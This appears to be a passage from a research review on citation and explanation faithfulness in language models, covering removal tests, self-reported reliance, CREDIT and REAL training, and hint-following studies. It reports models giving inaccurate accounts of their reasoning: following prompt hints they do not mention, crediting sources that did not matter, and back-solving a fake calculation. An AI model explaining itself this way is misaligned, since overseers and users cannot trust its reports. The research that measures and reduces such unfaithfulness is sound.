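Researchers can also look for overlap in a model's internal state. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's direct answer depends on the same internal features that are active when it answers after a chain of thought. They studied whole rationales, not quotations or citations.

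They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic or kind of text. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record the active features at the answer.
2. The model answers after writing a rationale, and they record the features at the same point.
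3. They measure how similar the two sets are, using Jaccard similarity and two measures that take the strength of the features into account.
4. They subtract the shared features from the model's internal state in the direct run and measure how far the answer's probability falls.

The fourth step is a removal test on the model's internal features. Across five models and four datasets, the overlap was generally high but was a poor predictor of the removal's effect. Even with the overlap measure that best tracked the causal effect, only 54% of answers with above-median overlap also had an above-median causal effect, compared with about 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Internal overlap therefore has much the same weakness as word overlap.

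The shared features mattered as a group. Removing the same number of features active in only one run had almost no effect. Removing the strongest features from the direct run had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so some of the shared features' importance may come from their strength. The effect also varied greatly between layers, by as much as 0.3 between neighboring layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

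Wang and colleagues interpret a large effect as evidence that the rationale is faithful. The effect shows that the direct answer depended on features that were also active after the rationale, but it doesn't show that the rationale activated them. Both prompts contain the same question, which could have activated the features each time. The researchers also found that some shared features in influential layers had no counterpart in the rationale's wording. Because they removed all the shared features in a layer together, the experiment doesn't establish which of them affected the answer.

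### Information that is present and information that is used

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter standard for claims about what a model used. Information may be present in a model's internal state without affecting the output. Changing that state may also alter the output for reasons that have nothing to do with the information. The standard therefore requires a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but does not contain the information in question:

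Specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

Removing an unquoted span serves the same purpose in a removal test. For the sentence about Kampala, the closest match would be another sentence about Uganda that doesn't name the capital.

Eftekharizadeh tested the standard on explanations that models wrote after answering. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate at which they chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The question was whether the cue also affected the computation that produced the explanation. Three kinds of evidence seemed to suggest that it did, and each required its own control:

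| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for any text | Test other components of the same type in the same layers |
| Copying the internal state from the answering run changes the explanation | Copying any state would change it | Copy the state from a run with a different cue |
| Removing a pattern that encodes the cue changes the explanation | The procedure for finding the pattern would produce an influential one anyway | Find a pattern in the same way after scrambling the cue labels |

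In the second row, copying the state from a run with the original cue moved the measured output by 0.194, and copying it from a run with a different cue moved the output by 0.189. The effect hardly depended on which option the expert had named.

The third kind of evidence initially looked strongest in Llama-3.2-3B. Eftekharizadeh could reconstruct the difference between two cues from the model's internal state with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Removing the pattern changed the probabilities for the next word of the explanation by 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. This effect was small, but larger than the effect of removing a random pattern with similar statistical properties. However, a pattern found with scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect was not specific to the cue.

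None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it on one measure, but the real intervention changed the model's state about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, which could explain its larger effect. The comparison also changed two things at once, because only the original cue, not its replacement, agreed with the answer the model was explaining.

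Eftekharizadeh leaves open the possibility that the explanations depended on the cue. The information might have reached them through another part of the model or in a form that these methods could not detect. A failed test means only that the experiment has not shown that the model used the information.

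## Whether models can report which evidence they used

Removal tests and attribution scores require extra runs of a model or access to its internal state, and most readers have neither. But a reader can ask the model which sources its answer depended on. In October 2026, *Did the Model Use That?* tested how accurate the replies are. Every prompt ended with an instruction to add a last line beginning "RELIED ON". In this line, the model had to name any supplied information that its answer depended on, or write "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge alone. It did not have to quote the information.

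### Influence, omissions and false attributions

Each source in the study points to a known answer. The researchers collected one answer from the model with the source in the prompt and four without it. Let c be the number of those four that match the source's answer.

- The source is influential if the model's answer matches it and c is 0 or 1.
- It is non-influential if the model's answer does not match it, or if c is 3 or 4.
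- It is unscored if the model's answer matches it and c is 2.

For example, a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to report its sources made both an omission and a false attribution. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in the TV series *Dallas*, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without a suggestion. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it switched to that answer but ended with "RELIED ON: none", omitting the suggestion that had changed its answer. Asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, it answered 32 all four times without a suggestion. When a user suggested 32, it gave the same answer but falsely credited the user.

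The study scores models by balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential sources credited + share of non-influential sources not credited)

Suppose 20 of 100 sources are influential. The table compares three hypothetical models.

| Model | Influential sources credited | Non-influential sources credited | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never credits a source | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 0.50 |
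| Always credits the source | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Credits selectively | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 88% | 0.85 |

The model that never credits a source with affecting the answer scores well on ordinary accuracy, because most sources in this example made no difference. Its balanced accuracy is the same as that of random guessing.

### Eleven frontier models

The researchers tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, phrased as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows six of the models.

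| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. They rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in the response either.

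GPT-5 mini credited the largest share of influential suggestions, 71%, but it also credited 65% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.09. Only about 8% of the suggestions given to GPT-5 mini were influential, and a credit raises the probability that a suggestion was influential by less than one percentage point. For GPT-5.5, a credit roughly doubles that probability, from about 8% to 17%. Claude Opus 5.5's credits are more informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 5, but it omits nine in ten influential suggestions, so a report of "none" is almost no evidence that the suggestions had no influence.

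How a source is presented also affects how accurately a model reports using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. When the researchers put an answer key in the system prompt, labeled as for grading only, the model credited 92% of the influential keys and none of the others. When they put the answer there as neutral context, it credited the note 100% of the time when it was influential and 96% when it was not. The two system prompts differed mainly in wording.

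The instruction could be part of the problem, because "depends on" might reasonably cover a suggestion that the model considered and agreed with. The researchers tried a stricter instruction on three open models, telling them to name information only if the answer would have been different without it. Qwen3-8B improved slightly but still named only about one in five influential suggestions, and the other two did not improve. The researchers did not try the stricter instruction on the commercial models.

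### Training models to report dependence

The study's training procedure, CREDIT, has four steps:

1. The model answers questions that come with a source, and adds its "RELIED ON" line.
2. The researchers label each source as influential or non-influential by the rule above, and discard unscored ones.
3. They replace only the last line. For an influential source, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". For a non-influential source, the new line is "RELIED ON: none".
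4. They train the model on its own reasoning and answers with the corrected lines.

The labels come from the model's own behavior, so no one has to annotate the data. The training sources were user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table gives the results for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | Omissions after | False attributions after |
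|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

On the 1,708 questions used for the commercial models, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. As a control, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples but replaced each one's last line with that of another example chosen at random. This model scored 0.50, so the improvement came from the labels rather than from practice in writing the line.

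These scores make the task look easier than it is. A program that credits a suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score 0.76 to 0.89, because a model seldom gives a wrong answer that a user has suggested unless the suggestion influenced it. The program fails when the answer matches the suggestion but the model might have known it anyway, as in the Kampala case. Among answers that matched the suggestion, the program scores 0.50 by definition, while the two trained Qwen models and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model scored 0.74 to 0.82 on the trivia questions and 0.69 to 0.75 on the larger set. This gain is smaller, but it gives readers information they couldn't get by comparing the answer with the suggestion themselves.

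Training only the reasoning did not make the last line accurate. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to say in its reasoning when a suggestion was shaping its answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the last line. The training examples had kept the original last lines, which often gave "none" for influential suggestions, so the model might have learned to write "none". But the last line's accuracy was still 0.50 when the researchers excluded that line from training, so a reader who sees only the final answer would not benefit from the more accurate reasoning.

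CREDIT can cause a model's final report of the evidence it used to contradict its reasoning. One trained model wrote in its reasoning that it had relied on a tag in the question's metadata, then ended its answer with "RELIED ON: none". Among responses whose reasoning contained a draft of this last line, the final version contradicted the draft in 26%, compared with 2% before training.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning it in its explanation if, and only if, it had changed the decision. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66 on the kind of insertion used in training. Supervised training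 to predict whether an insertion had changed the decision taught the models to detect influence but not to mention it in their explanations. One weakness is that they labeled the insertions using the original model's decisions. As training changed the model, its decisions may have shifted toward the old labels, which would raise the score without making the model better at reporting what influenced it.

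### New kinds of source

The table shows how well CREDIT worked for Qwen3-8B on three kinds of source that were not in its training data.

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata attached to the question | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| A user who claims to be an expert | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| A note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The gains for metadata and claimed expertise fell to 0.04 and 0.08 when these sources were worded differently. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to attribute its answers either to the user or to nothing.

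The test closest to ordinary evidence used passages written to argue for wrong answers to science questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B reported that the passage had influenced its answer in 98% of the cases where it had and 65% of the cases where it hadn't. After training, the first rate fell to between 86% and 92% and the second to between 21% and 38%, depending on the training run, so the improvement came from fewer false reports of influence.

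Prompts with two conflicting sources were harder. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.75 and 0.79, and the trained Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of cases where it influenced them.

### Dependence is not internal use

The labels record whether the answer depended on a source, not whether the model drew on it internally. In the Kampala case, the correct last line is therefore "none", even if the model took the name from the passage. But the instruction tells the model to write "none" when it answered from its own knowledge alone, so a reader who takes the line literally may conclude that the model did not use the passage, which the label does not establish.

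The rule would be more misleading when passages are redundant. If two passages contain the same fact and the model never learned it, the rule would label both non-influential and the correct line would be "none", even though the model needed one of them to answer. The study tested contradictory sources, so it does not show how trained models handle sources that agree.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what models rely on when they report where an answer came from. They gave four open models a document and asked for a fact, such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer had come from the document ("context") or from memory ("knowledge"). The models reported "context" when the document stated that the capital is Paris. When the document was unrelated, they gave the same answer but reported "knowledge".

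The researchers then replaced the document after the model had answered but before it reported its source. The report never changed, even when the new document contradicted it, so the models were not simply rereading the document. Next, they took the internal state the model had stored while processing the question and answer, and copied it into a run with a different document. In every case, the report changed to match the run the state came from.

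The model's report therefore depends on information it retains from when it answered. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether this information records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it. They also kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report, so the experiment does not measure how often such reports are accurate. By the rule in *Did the Model Use That?*, "context" would be a false attribution here, because these models could answer "Paris" without the document. It might still correctly identify where the model got the word.

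A model can report accurately without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple classifier given only a representation of the input did as well as the models' own reports on the tasks examined. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their answers. The models improved, but they did not consistently predict their own behavior better than other models did. CREDIT may also rely partly on cues in the input. Among answers that matched the suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the answer with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the trained model's statement raised this to 0.87. Much of the information was therefore available from the question and the suggested answer, perhaps because obscure questions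 leave a model more open to suggestion.

### Training on missing evidence

CREDIT corrects the model's report without changing its answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead trained models that check claims to withhold their answer when the evidence is missing. The model receives a claim and numbered sentences. It decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information, and cites sentences by number.

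To measure dependence, the researchers remove the sentences the model cited, ask again, and repeat this for four rounds. Let a₀ be the share of correct verdicts at the start and aᵣ the share that still match the original correct verdict after round r.

- Immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀
- End-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀
- Ideal offset = 1 − the average of a₁ to a₄

Higher scores mean greater dependence on the evidence, despite the names of the last two. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.45, then 0.27, 0.18 and 0.18, the three scores are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.73.

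The training method, REAL, uses just two versions of each claim. The first includes all the claim's sentences and the correct verdict. The second leaves out the sentences that annotators marked as evidence, and its target is "not enough information", with no citation. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on claims about Wikipedia articles (FEVER) and also tested on climate claims. Both measures are percentages.

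| Training | FEVER: correct verdicts | FEVER: immediate sensitivity | Climate: correct verdicts | Climate: immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 43.8 | 69.4 | 37.1 |
| Standard, with all the evidence | 96.2 | 10.8 | 84.5 | 3.9 |
| REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 74.9 | 95.6 |

Standard training made the model more accurate and less dependent on the evidence it cited. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory, but their choice of claims is a simpler contributing cause. They excluded claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information", so standard training never taught the model to give that verdict. A model that has learned to always support or refute a claim will keep doing so when the evidence is removed, whether it remembers the fact or guesses.

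REAL was slightly less accurate than standard training on FEVER, but almost ten points less accurate on the climate claims. On two other sets, about science and COVID-19, the difference was at most one point.

Removing evidence can also produce wrong training labels, because annotators usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim rather than every relevant sentence. Suppose two sentences support the claim that Queen formed in London, but only one is marked. Removing the marked sentence leaves the other in place, yet the example is labeled "not enough information", so the model learns to disregard evidence it should accept.

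To reduce this problem, Deng and colleagues had three language models search for further evidence and kept the sentences that a majority selected. Without this step, the F1 score for finding evidence in the climate claims fell from 66.7 to 41.3. They attribute the fall to evidence left behind after removal. But adding the extra sentences raised F1 from 44.7 to 66.7 even in a model trained without any removals, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model more complete examples of what to cite.

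### What a reader could infer from a trained citation

Rewarding only correct answers is not enough to make citations more informative, since it left citation behavior essentially unchanged in the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested. Rewards based on removal do better in principle. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, scored possible citations for a statement with this formula:

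Reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

A citation gets a high reward if the model is likely to write the statement from the cited sentences alone and unlikely to write it without them. Training on citations chosen this way raised the average citation score on a set of long documents from 73.8 to 77.9. But that score measures whether the cited sentences support the statement, so it doesn't show that citations became a better sign of which evidence the model used. The reward also gives little guidance when the model already knows the fact. If the probability of "Kampala" is 0.95 with only the cited sentence and 0.94 without it, the reward is 0.01, about the same as for leaving out the citation.

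On CREDIT's larger question set, the trained Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer in 1,908 scored cases, and the suggestion was influential in 904 of them (47%). The model credited 68% of the influential suggestions and about 20% of the others, a figure inferred from its balanced accuracy. A credit therefore raises the probability that the suggestion was influential from 47% to about 75%, and a statement of "none" lowers it to about 27%. These statements are much more informative than the citation markers in *Cited but Unused*, but a reader who relied on them would still be wrong about one time in four. Asking the question once more without the suggestion would be more reliable. A single extra answer reproduced the study's labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to set each label. The trained model's statement is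 most useful when a reader cannot remove the source or when there are too many sources to test.

A citation from a model trained with REAL supports a stronger inference on claims like those in FEVER, because the model lost almost all its correct verdicts without the cited sentences. It still doesn't show that the model took the verdict from those sentences. A model could score just as well by learning to answer from memory when a relevant sentence is present and to answer "not enough information" when it is missing. Changing the fact in the sentence would show whether the model used it, but Deng and colleagues only removed evidence.

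## Documented cases of evidence quoted but not used

Quoted or cited evidence sometimes has no effect on an answer, for six main reasons that each call for a different test. Most of the documented cases involve citation markers, named sources or rationales that describe the input, and few involve verbatim quotations. Some studies show that the answer came from somewhere else. Others show only that the answer stayed the same without the evidence, which does not establish that the evidence went unused.

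### The answer came from memory

A model can answer from memory and then cite a passage it didn't need. The clearest cases are the 35 claims in *Cited but Unused* for which Qwen2.5-7B cited passages that no longer contained the claimed value, which is good evidence that it didn't use them. The substitution test exposed these cases, but an overlap score or an entailment check would miss similar ones in which the passage agrees with the model's memory.

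A case can also have more than one cause. Van Dort and Heuss's prompt for the Kampala question told the model to cite a relevant document, which may be part of why it quoted one.

### Another source sufficed

If two documents each state the answer, the model can answer using only one of them. It may then cite whichever document shares more words with the answer, as in the Heath Ledger example.

*ProvenAI* (June 2026) describes a case in which the cited documents seemed to differ from the influential ones. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, received ten documents and had to determine whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited two documents. Their titles exactly matched those the dataset lists as supporting evidence, so the model got a perfect score in the citation audit.

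The researchers then removed each document in turn, had the model answer again, and calculated:

Influence = 0.8 × (1 − Jaccard similarity of the two answers) + 0.2 × (1 − Jaccard similarity of the two sets of citations)

A document counted as influential if its score was at least the median of the ten scores and at least a fixed minimum.

| | Influential | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
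| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

*ProvenAI* labels the cited document below the threshold a "hallucinated citation". It suggests that passages about other American filmmakers helped to stabilize the answer.

The scores don't justify calling the document unused. The average influence score was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. If that average covers all ten documents, the lowest score was at least 0.65, which is possible only if the answers with and without that document had a Jaccard similarity of 0.44 or less. The document's influence was therefore low only compared with that of the others, and removing it still changed much of the answer's wording.

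The measure is also coarse, because it counts a reworded answer as a changed one. Nearly every removal produced a very high score, so the model may have been sensitive to any change in the prompt. The result comes from a single example, because the researchers switched off the removals in their full run of 7,405 questions to save computation. The example shows that an answer can pass a citation audit perfectly while uncited documents strongly affect it, but not that the model ignored a document it cited or that removing one left the output unchanged.

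*CiteShade* (2026) has better evidence that a model can cite one document when another caused the answer. It studies attacks in which a malicious document supplies a wrong answer and the model cites a different source for it. Across three kinds of attack, 32 wrong answers appeared to fit this description. The researchers deleted each source to measure how much less likely the wrong answer became, and confirmed the malicious document as the cause in only 15 of the 32. In one kind of attack, the cited source was the most influential in 7 of 13 cases, so those citations were accurate.

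Comparing cited titles with a list of correct ones can't detect this problem, but removing the sources separately and together can.

### A hint or bias in the prompt settled the answer

A cue in the prompt can lead a model to an answer that the model then justifies on other grounds. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who reordered the options in example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their choices in detail but never mentioned the ordering.

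In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with explicit hints. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the rationale acknowledged relying on the hint. The table omits the sixth hint, which changed the order of the options instead of adding text.

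| Hint | Answers it changed | Rationales that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favors this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

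Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in their rationales in 69.7% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. In the remaining 3,115 answers, the model followed a hint without acknowledging its role.

These rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 result. However, Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge may have applied a broader criterion. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the first classifier and 97.3% with a second, which searched for keywords before consulting other language models. Many rationales probably mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

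Readers who see only the final response are less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts mentioned it and none of the final responses did.

These experiments directly show that models omit hints, but they show less about the facts that the rationales do cite. The question contains the same facts with or without the hint, so those facts alone can't explain the switch. But the hint may have led the model to give some of them more weight, in which case they contributed to the answer. Researchers could test this by keeping the hint and deleting the cited facts. If the model still chose the hinted option, it didn't need those facts. Young's experiment did not include this test.

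Barez and colleagues also describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues with more direct evidence. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a calculation in which a cosine equaled 0.8 and the result was 4. An analysis of its internal state indicated that it took the answer from the hint, not from the calculation, and worked backward to find the 0.8 needed to reach 4.

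Running the prompt with and without the hint exposes its influence, which a truncation test can miss.

### The instructions demanded a quotation

A model may quote evidence because the prompt requires it, whether or not it needs the evidence to answer. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) shows how readily instructions change what models quote verbatim. Its default prompt asked for a short passage to support each clinical claim. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, all 14 models gave longer quotations, 1.27 times as long overall. The new quotations also supported the claims better, but the researchers did not test whether the models had used them.

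The closest test of requiring a model to justify its answer examined stated reasons rather than quotations. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave three small models questions with several candidate answers and a short profile of each candidate. The models explained what a rejected candidate lacked in 20.8% of cases without being asked and in 72.5% when asked, while accuracy stayed at about 68%. With or without the request, the profile contained the fact that the model had called missing in about 32% of the specific explanations.

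The unchanged accuracy suggests that asking for reasons did little to improve the answers. The reasons may still have mattered, and Rastogi found a case where one did. Llama-3.1-8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model chose that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

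In one of the three main comparisons, supplying the missing fact changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an unrelated sentence. The other two comparisons did not confirm this. A reason the model is required to give may therefore affect some answers but not others.

Other studies also found that prompts change explanations more easily than they change what the answer depends on:

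- Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, asked models to infer personality traits from text. Telling GPT-4o-mini to focus on linguistic evidence raised the share of explanations citing such evidence from 50.0% to 67.7%, without consistently improving predictions.
- *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote more steps, but the share that were necessary barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%.

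The closest evidence on quotations is the medical study by Afolabi and colleagues, but it had no comparison in which quoting was optional for the models.

A better test would be to ask the model each question with and without the requirement to quote, then remove the quoted passage and ask again. If the answer is the same without the requirement, the model didn't need to write the quotation, but it may still have needed the passage. Checking that the quotation matches the source exactly would not detect unused evidence, because a required quotation can be accurate even if the model didn't use it to answer.

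### The rationale mentioned an image, but the verdict followed the text

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can describe an image in detail and still base their answer on the text. Parcalabescu and Frank found that images contributed more to models' explanations than to their answers (cited in Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026, *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*).

In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use the evidence they quote when making moral judgments. The benchmark pairs 8,444 images with 21,977 written descriptions of actions. A model rates how acceptable each action is in the pictured situation, from 1 to 5, and writes a rationale. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from a stranger. The image shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place, which makes the offer seem less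 suspicious.

GPT-4o judged which evidence each rationale presented as necessary for the rating. A rationale that only described the image did not count as making it necessary. The researchers then replaced the necessary evidence with a gray patch for the image or a generic placeholder for the action, and asked for the rating again. The table shows how often the rating changed by at least one point.

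| Model | Image removed, when the rationale relied on the image | Text removed, when the rationale relied on the text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.1% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7% | 61.3% |

In every model, more than half of the ratings stayed the same without the image, even though the rationale appeared to rest on it.

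The comparison with text is less fair than it looks. Removing the text removes the action the model is supposed to judge, so the new rating may have little to do with the old one. Claude Opus 4.7 put 79% of its ratings in two of the five categories, so two unrelated ratings would differ at most about 67% of the time. Removing the text changed 63.1% of ratings. Removing the image changed 34.5%, roughly half of the 67% maximum, so the images probably had some effect.

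The labels are also uncertain. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 71.5% of 200 sampled rationales, although most disagreements were about whether the rationale relied on the image alone or on both sources.

Park and colleagues describe the removals as tests of sensitivity to the input, not as proof of what the model relied on internally. A rating could also stay the same because the text conveyed the same information as the image. In the water bottle example, the text says the person felt overheated.

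Models can also understate how much their answers depend on combining sources. Javadov and colleagues had ten models identify film genres from a plot summary and a poster. In 38% of cases, neither source alone produced the same answer as both together, but the models' own accounts implied this in only 14.3%.

A rationale can describe an image correctly but overstate how much the image affected the verdict. Checking the description for accuracy would not reveal this, but removing the image, or replacing it with one that should change the verdict, can.

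### The quoted name added nothing to the words around it

In the legal audit by Sadhu and colleagues, replacing a precedent's name changed relatively few verdicts. This doesn't show that the models didn't use the precedent, because the surrounding text may have provided enough information without the name.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) replaced the names of three Spanish party leaders and their parties in posts on X, but the remaining text could still identify the source. For example, a post defending the government could plausibly come only from Pedro Sánchez. A keyword search flagged 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one of the three leaders.

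Names can still affect a model's answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), changing only how a prompt described the source of a wrong answer changed how often models accepted that answer. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that the exact name of a public figure raised the scores that some models gave in a screening task, while a name that shared only the first name or surname made no reliable difference. To test whether a name affected an answer, researchers need to change the name and the surrounding text separately. Checking that the model named the correct source would not show this.

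### The reverse error

The uncited documents in *ProvenAI* and the unacknowledged hints in *Lie to Me* are examples of the reverse error, in which a model uses something it doesn't mention. Testing the quoted evidence can't find these omissions, because the researcher has to change something the model left out.

An explanation can both omit the real cause and credit a false one. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted reasons in models' reasoning for leaving out an expected answer, such as Einstein, and then examined how the models explained leaving it out. An evasive explanation only omits the planted reason, because it gives no specific cause, while a fabricated one also credits a different cause that contradicts the planted reason and did not produce the result.

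### The six groups compared

| Why the evidence made no difference | Case | Test that exposes it | Test that misses it | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer came from memory | *Cited but Unused*: 35 cited claims kept a value that was no longer in the passages | Substitution test | Overlap score or entailment check on the original passages | Non-use of the cited passages for that value |
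| Another source sufficed | *ProvenAI*: one of two cited documents had less influence than seven uncited ones | Removing sources separately and together | Comparing cited titles with the correct ones | Lower relative influence, not non-use or an unchanged output |
| A hint or bias settled the answer | Young: 3,115 answers followed a hint that the rationale did not acknowledge | Asking with and without the hint | Truncation test | The hint changed the answer; non-use of the stated reasons is an inference |
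| The instructions demanded a quotation | Rastogi: asking for reasons produced many more of them (no quotations tested) | Asking with and without the requirement, then removing the quoted text | Exact substring match | Unchanged average accuracy, not non-use |
| The verdict followed the text, not the image | Park and colleagues: 56.5% to 68.9% of ratings stayed the same without the image | Removing or replacing the image | Checking the description against the image | Unchanged ratings, not non-use |
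| The name added nothing | Sadhu and colleagues: at least 78.3% of verdicts stayed the same without the precedent's name | Changing the name and the surrounding text separately | Checking that the name is correct | Unchanged verdicts, not non-use |
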